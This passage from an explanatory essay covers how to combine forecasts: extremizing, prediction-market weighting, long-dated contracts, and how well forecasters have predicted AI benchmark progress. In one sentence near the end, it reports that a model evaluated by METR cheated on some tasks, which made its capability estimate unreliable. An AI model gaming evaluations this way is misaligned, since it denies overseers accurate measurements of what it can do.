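| 50% | 16% | 0.04% |
| 10% | 62% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 95% | 3.6% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 27% |

Every row uses the same exponent, yet the 1.9% risk becomes anything from 0.04% to 27%. Extremizing away from 50% treats a 1.9% forecast of a rare event as strong evidence that the event won't happen. But if such events normally happen one time in a thousand, the same forecast is strong evidence that this one is unusually likely. According to Lichtendahl and colleagues, many existing methods either assume a prior of 50% or ignore the prior. Analysts can look up the base rate for rain or loan defaults, but they have to choose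 one for unprecedented events, such as human extinction caused by AI.

Neyman and Roughgarden's argument for extremizing doesn't need an exact model of who knows what. They consider an analyst who sees the forecasts and knows the prior, and look for a rule that does reasonably well however the experts' information overlaps. Their rule works on the forecasts themselves instead of on log-odds:

result = prior + d × (average − prior)

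The recommended factor d is about 1.29 for two experts, 1.53 for five and 1.63 for ten, and it never exceeds about 1.73. For the two people with the coin, this gives 71.5%, a compromise between 2/3, the right answer if they saw the same flip, and 3/4, the right answer if they saw different flips. The rule also works for quantities that have no natural extremes. In one example, economic growth is normally 3% and three models predict 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%, which average 1.3%. A factor of 1.42 moves this further from 3%, to 0.6%.

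A rule's guarantee is the share of the possible improvement over the prior that it is certain to deliver, where 100% is what someone with all the experts' information would achieve. For two experts, trusting one at random guarantees 50%, averaging guarantees 71%, and extremizing, which uses the prior, guarantees 76%. No method can guarantee more than 71% without knowing the prior. For seven experts, the guarantees fall to 14%, 25% and 31%, respectively.

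These guarantees depend on one condition, which is roughly that each new piece of information helps less the more one already knows. Without it, pooling can fail. Suppose two experts each see a different random bit, and the event happens if the bits differ. Each expert can only forecast 50%, although together they know the answer for certain. No formula for combining the two forecasts can recover that answer.

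Even when the condition holds, the ideal factor depends on how much information the experts share. For ten experts, it can be as high as ten if their information is entirely separate, and it is one if they all have the same information. The modest factors that Neyman and Roughgarden recommend are a compromise between these extremes.

### When extremizing makes things worse

Extremizing improves the Brier score only if the crowd is underconfident. Moving a forecast from 70% to 84% improves the expected score if such events happen more than 77% of the time, the midpoint of the two forecasts, and worsens it if they happen less often. If they happen only 60% of the time, the crowd is already overconfident, and the best exponent is about 0.5. In work after the first year, Baron and colleagues found cases where the best exponent was below 1, presumably because the forecasts were already too extreme.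 On Metaculus, extremizing made overconfident forecasts of AI dates worse.

Overlapping information can also reverse the correction. Lichtendahl and colleagues have two experts estimate whether a borrower will default. In a version with round numbers, both start by treating every default rate as equally likely, and each looks at two past loans. The first expert's loans both defaulted, so that expert says 75%. Only one of the second expert's loans did, so that expert says 50%, and the average is 62.5%. If the experts looked at four different loans, three of the four defaulted, and the right answer is 66.7%. If one loan was in both samples, it must have defaulted, so the experts saw three loans in total, two of which defaulted. The right answer is then 60%, which is below the average because the average counts the shared default twice.

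Forecasters of AI progress probably share a lot of evidence, since many follow the same benchmark results and read the same arguments, and some know one another. Neyman uses medical tests to illustrate the mistake of treating shared evidence as independent. Suppose a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a positive test is ten times as likely for someone who has it. One positive test raises the probability to about 1%. A second, independent positive test would raise it to about 9%, but a second test that always repeats the first one's mistakes leaves it at 1%. A hundred forecasters who find the same essay convincing are closer to the repeated test than to independent ones.

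An exponent from political forecasting may also be wrong for AI because the questions differ. Questions in the tournament's first year stayed open for 56 days on average, and much of the uncertainty came from facts that somebody already knew. Baron and colleagues expect questions with more irreducible uncertainty, which no available information could remove, to need less extremizing. Much of the uncertainty about AI in 2040 is probably irreducible. Forecasters who say 60% may be allowing for discoveries and political decisions that nobody can foresee yet, and averaging more people's forecasts doesn't make those easier to predict.

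Exponents fitted to Brier scores are particularly unreliable for small risks. If an event doesn't happen, lowering its forecast from 1.9% to 0.04% improves the score by less than 0.0004. If an event does happen, raising its forecast from 70% to 84% improves the score by about 0.066, more than 150 times as much. Questions in the middle of the scale therefore determine the exponent, and it may be far off for risks of a few percent. Such an error would matter to someone deciding how much to spend on protection, because a 1.9% risk is about fifty times as large as a 0.04% risk.

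Extremizing a forecast of a date mostly makes it look more certain. If an analyst squares the odds of AGI by each year, the median year doesn't change, because 50% stays at 50%. But the years that marked the 25% and 75% points now mark the 10% and 90% points. If the middle 50% of a crowd's forecast ran from 2030 to 2050, the extremized forecast would put 80% of the probability between those years. This is justified only if the forecasters have different evidence about the date. If the group gives too little probability to surprises, extremizing makes its forecast even more overconfident.

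Baron and colleagues suggest asking forecasters about the information they lack. After giving a probability, each person could estimate their chance of being right if they had all the available information, or what share of the information available to others they think they have. The answers would be rough, since people have to guess at what they don't know. But a panel could collect them now, even for AI questions that won't resolve for decades, and an analyst could set a small exponent for a group whose members say they have seen most of the evidence.

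## Prediction markets as a system of weights

An analyst who pools forecasts has to choose weights and an exponent. In a prediction market, traders set their own weights through how much money they stake and how readily they trade when they think the price is wrong. People who know nothing about a question can stay out without affecting the forecast. Carl's 50% answers would not have harmed a market's forecast unless he had bet on them.

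### One trade, step by step

On 7 May 2025, the US exchange Kalshi listed a contract that would pay $1 if US consumer prices had risen by more than 0.3% in April. The site showed a 28% chance because the last trade was at 28 cents. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) uses this market to explain how trading works. The cheapest offers were 32 cents for a Yes contract and 72 cents for a No contract, which pays $1 if the event doesn't happen. Nora, a trader who thinks the chance is 50%, would expect to profit by buying Yes at 32 cents.

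1. Nora compares the Yes offer with her belief. Under the fee schedule in the study, accepting an offer at price P costs 0.07 × P × (1 − P) dollars. Each contract therefore costs her about 33.5 cents, and she expects to get back 50.
2. She accepts the offer. Other traders are selling only $33.60 worth of contracts at 32 cents, and another $3,336 worth at 33 cents.
3. The site updates to the price of her latest trade. A single contract raises the displayed chance from 28% to 32%, but pushing it above 33% would cost her about $3,370 plus fees.
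4. Six days later the government publishes the inflation figure, and each contract pays $1 or nothing.

Omar thinks the chance is 30%. A Yes contract would cost him 33.5 cents for an expected payout of 30 cents, and a No contract would cost 73.4 cents for an expected payout of 70 cents. Neither offer is worth accepting, so he doesn't affect the price unless he posts his own offer and someone accepts it.

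How much people stake depends on their money and on how far the price is from their belief. Economists often assume that traders maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth, which makes them wary of losing everything. Without fees, someone who believes an event has probability q and sees a price p then stakes this share of their money:

(q − p) / (1 − p) on Yes if q is above p, or (p − q) / p on No if q is below p

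The price settles where traders want equal numbers of Yes and No contracts, which is the average of their beliefs weighted by money. Suppose Pia has $9,000 and thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening, while Quinn has $1,000 and thinks it has a 30% chance. The price is 75 cents. At that price, Pia spends $1,800 on 2,400 Yes contracts and Quinn spends $600 on 2,400 No contracts. If the event happens, Pia ends up with $9,600 and Quinn with $400, so Pia's weight in their next market rises from 90% to 96%. If it doesn't, her weight falls to 72%. The market produces the same weights as Bayes' rule without anyone scoring the forecasters.

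The starting weights, however, are just bank balances. Pia counts nine times as much as Quinn in their first market because she is richer. The neat result also depends on how traders handle risk. Bürgi and colleagues describe a 2006 model by the economist Charles Manski in which people who don't mind risk put all their money on one side. In that model, the average belief behind a price p can be anywhere from p² to 2p − p², so a price of 30 cents could come from an average belief anywhere from 9% to 51%.

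### The marginal-trader hypothesis

In 1988, members of the University of Iowa traded on the US presidential election in an experimental market, and its prices predicted the vote shares better than opinion polls did. The traders were an unusual group, and many let their politics affect their judgment. Robert Forsythe and colleagues explained the result in 1992 with the marginal-trader hypothesis, which holds that a small group of active, unbiased traders sets the price because they trade whenever it strays from the evidence. Later work on the Iowa markets is consistent with this hypothesis. *Results from a dozen years of election futures markets research* (Berg et al., 2008) analyzes 49 markets on 41 elections in 13 countries and finds that the prices were often more accurate than polls.

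The hypothesis holds only if the unbiased traders have most of the money, or are at least willing to stake much more than the biased traders. In the wealth-weighted model, if the biased traders' estimates are 20 points too high, the price is two points too high when they hold 10% of the money and ten points too high when they hold half.

The Iowa markets were too small to show whether this works with large sums, since each person could invest at most $500. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, tested the hypothesis on $338 million of trades from Kalshi's 2024 election markets, using data that Kalshi supplied. The traders were 86% male, and half were under 30. People who traded only once put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris and had the worst returns. People with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, so dedicated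 traders had almost all the weight even though anyone could take part. The politics of these traders' home areas was unrelated to which side they bought.

Kalshi's prices also scored better than three leading poll-based forecasts in the presidential race, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The markets gave Donald Trump, who won, a higher chance than the forecasts did, and would have scored worse if Harris had won. The seven battleground states provide less evidence than seven independent tests would, because they tend to swing together.

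Studies of Polymarket also find that a small minority of accounts contributes most to accuracy. The finance researcher Roberto Gomez-Cram, in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, describes an analysis of 1.7 million accounts and $13.7 billion of trading between 2023 and 2025. About 3% of accounts earned profits persistently, and their trades accounted for most of the movement of prices towards the eventual outcome. The other accounts generated most of the volume without making prices more accurate, and their losses funded the skilled minority's profits.

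Those losses may be useful. *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds* notes that people who trade without information can push prices away from their proper value, but that without them informed traders would earn less and have less reason to do research. A website that pools stated probabilities gets no such benefit from its casual forecasters.

It is less clear that the winners are good forecasters. According to LeCompte's summary of the same Polymarket analysis in *Wisdom of a Few?*, only 44% of the traders classed as skilled were still skilled in data not used to classify them. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, studied 588 million trades and found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. Profits persisted modestly from month to month, but this may reflect which accounts stayed in the sample instead of skill. The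 successful traders mostly posted offers and waited, while the unsuccessful ones accepted existing offers. Some of the money therefore goes to people who are patient about prices, which may have little to do with judging probabilities.

### When money and knowledge come apart

A very rich trader can move even a large market. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) describes how a French trader's $45 million bet on Trump in 2024 temporarily pushed up Trump's odds on Polymarket. Trump won, but other people could not tell from the price whether the trader knew something or was merely confident.

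Limits on stakes prevent this, but they also stop the best-informed traders from correcting errors. The exchange PredictIt allows each trader only $850 per contract. In its 2016 presidential market, registered Democrats placed 36% of their shares on Trump, and registered Republicans placed 58%. In 2024, its forecasts of the national race scored better than the poll-based models but worse than markets without the cap.

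Thrill-seekers cause a more regular error because they like cheap contracts with large payouts. Bürgi and colleagues looked at more than 300,000 Kalshi prices from the last ten days before each market closed. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money, while contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. If a 5-cent contract loses that much on average, the event happens only about 2% of the time. Anyone who reads a low price as a probability will therefore overestimate a small risk, perhaps by a factor of two or more. The bias seems to be shrinking over time.

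Small markets have few dedicated traders to correct mistakes. Six days before the 2024 election, Kalshi opened contracts on 24 US House races, which drew less than $250,000 in total. Their Brier score was 0.241, against 0.192 for FiveThirtyEight's model (lower is better). Large volume doesn't always mean more information either. *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026) examined 679 of Polymarket's busiest contracts and classed 515 of them as well calibrated. It attributed 22% of the volume to attention, all of it in 19 contracts, mostly on the 2024 US election.

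### Markets against polls

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports an experiment in which the Good Judgment Project compared prediction markets with polls of forecasters. The project randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to a market or a poll over two seasons and 261 events. Traders bought and sold contracts among themselves and were ranked by earnings. Poll participants gave probabilities, alone or in teams, and were ranked by Brier score. As the section on track records explained, market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the polls but less accurate than team polls that the researchers had weighted and recalibrated.

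Pavel Atanasov, who led the study, puts the reduction in error at 10 to 20% in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*. He also reports that traders often misjudge when to bet a lot or a little, which adds noise to the weights. Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* notes that the comparison excluded superforecasters, so they can't explain the polls' success. Teamwork might explain it, since the winning polls came from people who could share what they knew. The market had hundreds of traders using play money, and Atanasov accepts that thousands of people with real money might have done better.

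In the third year, the project removed most of these differences by requiring each of 535 traders to state a probability before placing an order. The two forecasts therefore came from the same people with the same information. The table gives the results for 113 questions on the older 0 to 2 Brier scale.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Plain average of stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Most recent 20% of beliefs only | 0.249 |
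| The same, weighted by past accuracy | 0.217 |
| The same, then extremized | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |

The traders' beliefs scored 0.283 and the market price scored 0.227, where lower is better. Trading therefore achieved most of the improvement that the analyst's three adjustments did, without anyone keeping records of past accuracy. The adjusted beliefs scored 0.210, but the difference from the price could be chance. A simple average of the price and the adjusted beliefs was significantly better than the price alone, so the traders' answers contained information that their trades had not put into the price. Extremizing improved the beliefs but not the price.

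Later results suggest that the choice of people matters more than the choice between a market and a poll. *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on 136 questions in the tournament's last year. On the same 0 to 2 scale, ordinary forecasters scored 0.215 in the market and 0.203 in polls, a gap that could be due to chance. Superforecasters scored 0.173 in the market and 0.156 in polls, though there were fewer than a third as many of them. Earnings are a noisier measure of skill than Brier scores, because one lucky bet can make a trader rich. Even so, superforecasters whom the project had found through market earnings did as well in later polls as those found through polls.

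Markets perform worst with few traders, which is common for specialized questions about AI. In laboratory experiments with few traders and complex information, Healy et al. (2010), in *Prediction markets*, found that repeated rounds of polling beat a market. An automated trader that always quotes a price can help. The Good Judgment Project used one in its third year, and that market was more accurate than one in which people could trade only with one another, especially on questions with little activity. An automated trader also makes weights easy to see. In a new market at $50, buying 100 contracts moved the price to $59.87, no matter who bought them.

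### Contracts that pay out years from now

Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets put AGI in the 2030s. A trader who wants to correct such a forecast may have to wait a decade to be paid. Suppose a contract pays $1 in nine years if an event happens, and Rosa thinks the chance is 50%. She could earn 5% a year elsewhere, so the most she will pay is

0.50 / 1.05⁹ ≈ 0.32 dollars

She will also pay at most 32 cents for a No contract, and buying No at 32 cents is the same as selling Yes at 68. If the price of Yes is between 32 and 68 cents, Rosa doesn't trade. A market made up entirely of people like her could show 35% or 65% for years, although everyone in it believes 50%. The range widens as the wait gets longer and as the return traders can get elsewhere rises.

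| Years until payout | Wants 5% a year | Wants 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 to 52 cents | 42 to 58 cents |
| 3 | 43 to 57 cents | 29 to 71 cents |
| 9 | 32 to 68 cents | 10 to 90 cents |
| 20 | 19 to 81 cents | 1 to 99 cents |

The last column matters because good traders can earn high returns on short questions. They lose the most by locking up money for nine years, so they are the least likely to correct prices on distant questions. People who accept a low return then set those prices, and many of them may be betting for fun or to show support for a view. The market therefore gives casual traders more weight on the questions where a dedicated forecaster's opinion would be most useful.

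If all traders share one belief and want a 5% annual return, a price of 40 cents on a nine-year contract is consistent with any belief from 7% to 62%. For a one-year contract at the same price, the range is 37% to 42%.

Real contracts on AGI would be a little different, because a contract on AGI by a certain year can pay Yes holders as soon as AGI arrives. If Rosa thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving during the nine years, and is equally likely to arrive at any time in that period, she will pay up to 40 cents for Yes and still only 32 for No. Her range becomes 40 to 68 cents, so its midpoint is above her 50% estimate. A contract on human extinction would not work, since nobody could collect the winnings on Yes.

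A platform can narrow the range by paying interest on open positions. If it paid 4% a year on the purchase price, Rosa's original range of 32 to 68 cents would shrink to about 44 to 56 cents. Traders can also sell before the market resolves. Someone who expects next year's AI models to change many minds can buy now and sell to the people who change theirs, but this is partly a bet on when other traders will notice.

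The evidence on long contracts mostly agrees with the arithmetic. Bürgi and colleagues cite a 2013 study of the exchange Intrade by Lionel Page and Robert Clemen. Long before a market closed, prices were too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones, but this error disappeared near closing. Discounting could explain this, since few people will tie up 90 cents for years to earn 10.

In the Good Judgment experiment with stated beliefs, prices were more accurate than the beliefs just before a question resolved, but the beliefs did relatively better with each extra month before resolution. When buyers' and sellers' offers were close together, the two were about equally accurate three months before the end. Discounting was probably not the main reason, because reluctance to lock up money should mostly have made prices badly calibrated, whereas in the first half of a question's life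 the beliefs were better mainly at telling which events would happen. Longer questions may give traders less feedback and less news to act on.

*Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) notes that election markets have beaten opinion polls over long horizons. This is a weak counterexample, because polls measure how people would vote now and so are easy to beat months before an election. Much of the evidence for accurate prices also comes from very short markets. In the Kalshi data, the most common length was 24 hours.

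### Play money and traders with a stake in AI

Traders using play money don't lose real interest, and their markets can produce good forecasts. Manifold's prices are well calibrated, according to *Crowds Believe in You* (2026). But a trader who locks up points for nine years still can't use them on quicker questions. Thin markets are also easy to disturb. Trades placed at random on Manifold distorted prices for weeks, especially in markets with few traders.

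Some people who trade on AI have a financial interest in the outcome beyond the contract itself. Suppose Sam works for an AI company and thinks there is a 40% chance of AGI by 2035. Because of his shares, he would have $1 million if it arrives by then and $100,000 if it doesn't. If he maximizes the expected logarithm of his wealth, an extra dollar is worth ten times as much to him if AGI doesn't arrive. Ignoring the delay before payout, he would pay up to 94 cents for his first No contract, which pays $1 if AGI doesn't arrive, although he thinks the chance of that is only 60%. He is buying insurance, and his trades push the price of a Yes contract below the 40 cents that matches his belief. An illustrator who expects AGI to destroy her income would overpay for Yes for the same reason. If people like Sam have more money than people like her, the price of Yes will be too low.

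Trades by someone with inside knowledge, such as a planned release date, make the price more accurate. Akey and colleagues examined Polymarket's most successful accounts and concluded that insider trading was unlikely to explain the biggest winners' results.

Traders may also put too much trust in what companies say about their own plans. *Crowds Believe in You* finds that online markets overestimate how often people achieve goals they have set for themselves. It is unknown whether the same optimism extends to companies, but many AI questions ask whether a laboratory will meet its own target by a certain date. On such a question, a forecaster who knows how often laboratories have met past deadlines may be a better guide than the market price.

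## Checking whether a track record carries over to AI questions

Most scored forecasters earned their records on questions about politics and economics that resolved within months. Suppose Iris, the forecaster with a good record in the section on weights, earned it on 200 questions about elections and ceasefires. An analyst must decide how much that record should count when weighting Iris's AI forecasts.

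### The 2022 tournament

The most direct test so far comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and some about 2100, and the institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scores the 38 questions on bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI that had resolved by mid-2025.

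Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, describes this as like the gap between the 50th percentile and the 3rd.

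A good record in political forecasting was worth about as much as expertise in the subject, and both were worth much more than a general education. Superforecasters did about as well as specialists on the specialists' own questions, which is some evidence that forecasting skill carries over. But the questions covered a mix of subjects, and a tie over 38 of them can hide large differences on a single subject.

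Pooling forecasts helped more than choosing between the groups. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, which would put it ahead of roughly five people in six. Individual forecasters did not beat two very simple rules, one that assumes nothing changes and one that extends the current trend. The median forecast probably beat the no-change rule, though the evidence is weak, and it did not beat the trend rule.

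The institute explains that many of the questions favored simple forecasting rules, since they asked about unlikely events that did not happen or about quantities that change slowly. A rule that predicts "no nuclear attack" every year scores very well until an attack happens. Still, anyone weighting forecasters by their record should also compare them with a trend line, because a person who beats the crowd but does worse than the trend line has not shown much knowledge of the subject.

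### Four questions about AI

The two groups did not perform equally well on AI questions. Four of the resolved questions concerned tests of AI systems: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), QuALITY (questions about long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to the progress that occurred.

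| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated progress. If these figures are the probabilities they gave to progress at least this fast, unbiased forecasters would average about 50%. The superforecasters were further off on every question, so an analyst might want to give the experts more weight on AI questions.

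Suppose the analyst starts with equal weights and applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each group's weight by the probability it gave to what happened. For the four outcomes, the experts' probabilities were 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters'. If the outcomes were independent, the combined ratio would be about 65, and the experts would get 98% of the weight.

The outcomes were far from independent, though. Rapid progress in large language models drove all four, so a forecaster who underestimated those models in 2022 was likely to miss every question. If the four questions count as one independent question, the right ratio is the geometric mean of the four ratios, about 2.8, and the experts get 74% of the weight. If they count as two, the experts get 89%. The evidence supports giving AI experts more weight on questions about AI benchmarks, but 74% is easier to defend than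 the 98% that comes from treating all four questions as independent.

The questions about climate technology are a reason for further caution. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did on both AI and climate technology. They were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, where progress was fast, but less accurate on climate technology, where it was slow.

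AI experts may have done better than superforecasters because they knew something about language models that superforecasters didn't. Or specialists may tend to expect a lot from their own field, and in AI those expectations happened to be right. These explanations call for different weights, because knowledge should keep helping while general optimism would hurt as soon as progress slowed. The four questions can't separate the explanations because they all resolved in the same direction. A useful test would include AI questions on which little progress occurred.

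### Short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs

The tournament also asked about risks by 2100, including human extinction. The institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared their views on these risks. The correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about the long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the most accurate participants had been much more or much less worried than the rest, an analyst would have had a reason to move the pooled risk estimate towards theirs.

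This has a simple consequence for track-record weights. The difference that weights make to an average is

weighted mean − plain mean = r × (spread of the weights / average weight) × spread of the forecasts

Suppose risk estimates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and the weights have a standard deviation of half their average. If the correlation between people's weights and their forecasts is 0.05, weighting moves the pooled estimate by 0.25 points. If the correlation is 0.5, weighting moves it by 2.5 points. When people's accuracy is unrelated to what they believe, weighting by accuracy produces almost the same mean as counting everyone equally, however unequal the weights are.

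Such weights do no harm, but they don't make an estimate more authoritative. A published risk estimate described as "weighted by track record" may be no different from the plain average.

Accurate forecasters may still have a better idea of long-run risk despite this finding. With 169 people, a true correlation of up to about 0.15 in either direction could easily produce a measured correlation near zero. Scores on 38 questions partly reflect luck, which weakens the measured correlation. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflects skill, the correlation between skill and belief is twice the measured one. The correlation also doesn't show who is right about 2100, because a group can be more accurate in the short run, hold the same range of long-run views as everyone else, and still be wrong.

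### Benchmark forecasts before the tournament

Forecasters had made similar underestimates in 2021, when Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI benchmark scores from Hypermind, a company that pays people for accurate predictions. The questions covered the best scores in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. At the time of the forecasts, the best system solved about 7% of the problems in MATH, and the forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022. The actual score was 50%, close to the 52% they had expected for 2025. They underestimated MMLU by less, expecting 57% when the actual score was 67.5%. They overestimated progress on a test of how well image classifiers resist deliberate tampering.

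In 2023 Steinhardt compared how well several groups had predicted the next round of results. The Metaculus crowd did best, slightly ahead of his own forecasts. Machine learning researchers recruited through Hypermind came next. Hypermind's ordinary forecasters and the superforecasters from the 2022 tournament came last.

That order fits poorly with both simple theories of expertise, since superforecasters had the best general records and did badly, while a volunteer crowd beat the professional researchers. People who choose to forecast AI on Metaculus may combine some knowledge of the subject with practice at giving probabilities, whereas the researchers mostly had only the knowledge. But the comparison rested on very few benchmarks. Steinhardt also used the same superforecasters' forecasts on some of the same tests as the tournament, so their poor showing partly repeats the tournament result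 and isn't a second, independent failure.

### Metaculus's record on AI

Metaculus has a longer list of resolved AI questions. In 2023 it published scores for 64 yes-or-no questions (10,497 forecasts by 2,052 users) and 88 numeric questions (13,683 forecasts by 1,114 users). The analysis compared the Community Prediction with the weighted and extremized Metaculus Prediction.

The numeric questions need a different score, because forecasters answer them with a whole probability distribution. Metaculus used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

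CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[outcome ≤ x])² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most x, and the bracket is 1 if the outcome was at most x and 0 otherwise. Metaculus first rescales each question's range to run from 0 to 1. The score is then the average Brier score over every possible threshold, so lower is better. If the outcome is 0.5, a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the range scores 0.083, one certain of 0.6 scores 0.1, and one certain of 0.9 scores 0.4.

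| Forecast | 64 yes-or-no questions (Brier) | 88 numeric questions (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Always 50%, or an even spread | 0.25 | 0.172 |

Both aggregates beat the uninformed baselines, by a wider margin on numeric questions. The weighted and extremized version was better by 0.025 on yes-or-no questions and worse by 0.007 on numeric ones.

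The yes-or-no result is the best evidence from Metaculus that a general track record carries over to AI questions, because users had earned their weights on all kinds of subjects. But the gap of 0.025 between the two aggregates may be due to chance. If the gap varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.15, its standard error over 64 questions is about 0.019, and the gap is not significant. If the standard deviation is 0.10, the gap is barely significant. Extremizing may also have produced some or all of the gain.

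The worse result on numeric questions is easier to explain. A Metaculus researcher found that the Community Prediction's worst forecasts were overconfident and that extremizing made them more so. The weights could still have helped there, but extremizing could have undone the benefit. An analyst forecasting AI dates could therefore reasonably keep the weights and skip the extremizing.

Few users had much of a track record on AI. The 2,052 users made an average of about five forecasts each on the yes-or-no questions, including revisions. Under the shrinking rule with k = 50, a person with five resolved AI questions keeps only 9% of their lead over the average. For almost everyone, then, weights have to be based on their record in other subjects or on no record at all.

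### The LEAP panel and the length of tasks

LEAP offers a newer test, because its questions concern current AI systems and some resolve within about a year. One question from late 2025 concerned LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

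The forecast for 2030 was thus five years too late, but its score was off by only about three problems. A reader pointed out that the hard subset had only 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2, the four leading models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the median expert's 14% amounts to about two. On a test that small, chance alone can move a score by ten points or more, so this question is much weaker evidence about who forecasts well than one based on hundreds of problems.

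In April and May 2026, LEAP asked about a measure from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it works:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take.
2. It runs an AI agent on each task, usually six times.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a human needs.
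4. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 80%.

A three-hour horizon means that the agent probably succeeds four times in five on tasks that take a person three hours. The agent usually works several times faster than the person.

The best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Panelists forecast the longest one that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The median was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, about double the best figure from less than three weeks earlier. The final answer can't be lower than that because the question is about a maximum, so the public's median was already too low with more than seven months to go. The experts' median was only 18 minutes above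 METR's figure.

Trend extrapolation would have done about as well as the panel. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that software time horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. Starting from 1.5 hours in April, a doubling time of six to seven months gives 3.4 to 3.9 hours by the end of December. The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts were at the low end of that range.

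Ajeya Cotra's forecast is a useful comparison because she has forecast AI for years and now works at METR. In January 2026 she predicted the best 50% horizon, which is longer than the 80% horizon. The leading model's 50% horizon was then about five hours. Extending the trend gave a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised this to a median of 24, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Anthropic's next model, released two and a half months after its previous one, had a horizon of about 12 hours. By March she thought her forecast was much too conservative, so her knowledge had moved her in the right direction from the trend, but not far enough.

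The measurements are too rough to rank forecasters finely. The 12-hour figure had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move each horizon by a factor of 2.3, whereas the medians of LEAP's three groups differ by a factor of less than 1.2. If the true answer were 12 hours, the experts and superforecasters would both have been 1.8 doublings too low and the public 2, a difference too small for any sensible weighting rule to use.

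Counting errors in doublings also assumes that each doubling is about equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30, then rises steadily with the logarithm of the time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Doublings are a fair unit for scoring the 2026 question, but a record of good forecasts from the years of short tasks may partly reflect easier doublings.

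By mid-2026 the best models had also begun to exceed what the tasks could reliably measure. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. In June METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. The estimated horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considers none of these estimates robust. The same month, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities, although the results looked roughly on trend. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the abilities most relevant to AI research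 as getting harder to measure.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September by converting scores on a general index of AI ability into METR's units. If that is close, the panel's medians for December were too low by a factor of seven or more, and its dates for eight-hour tasks were too late. The median expert expected those by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037.

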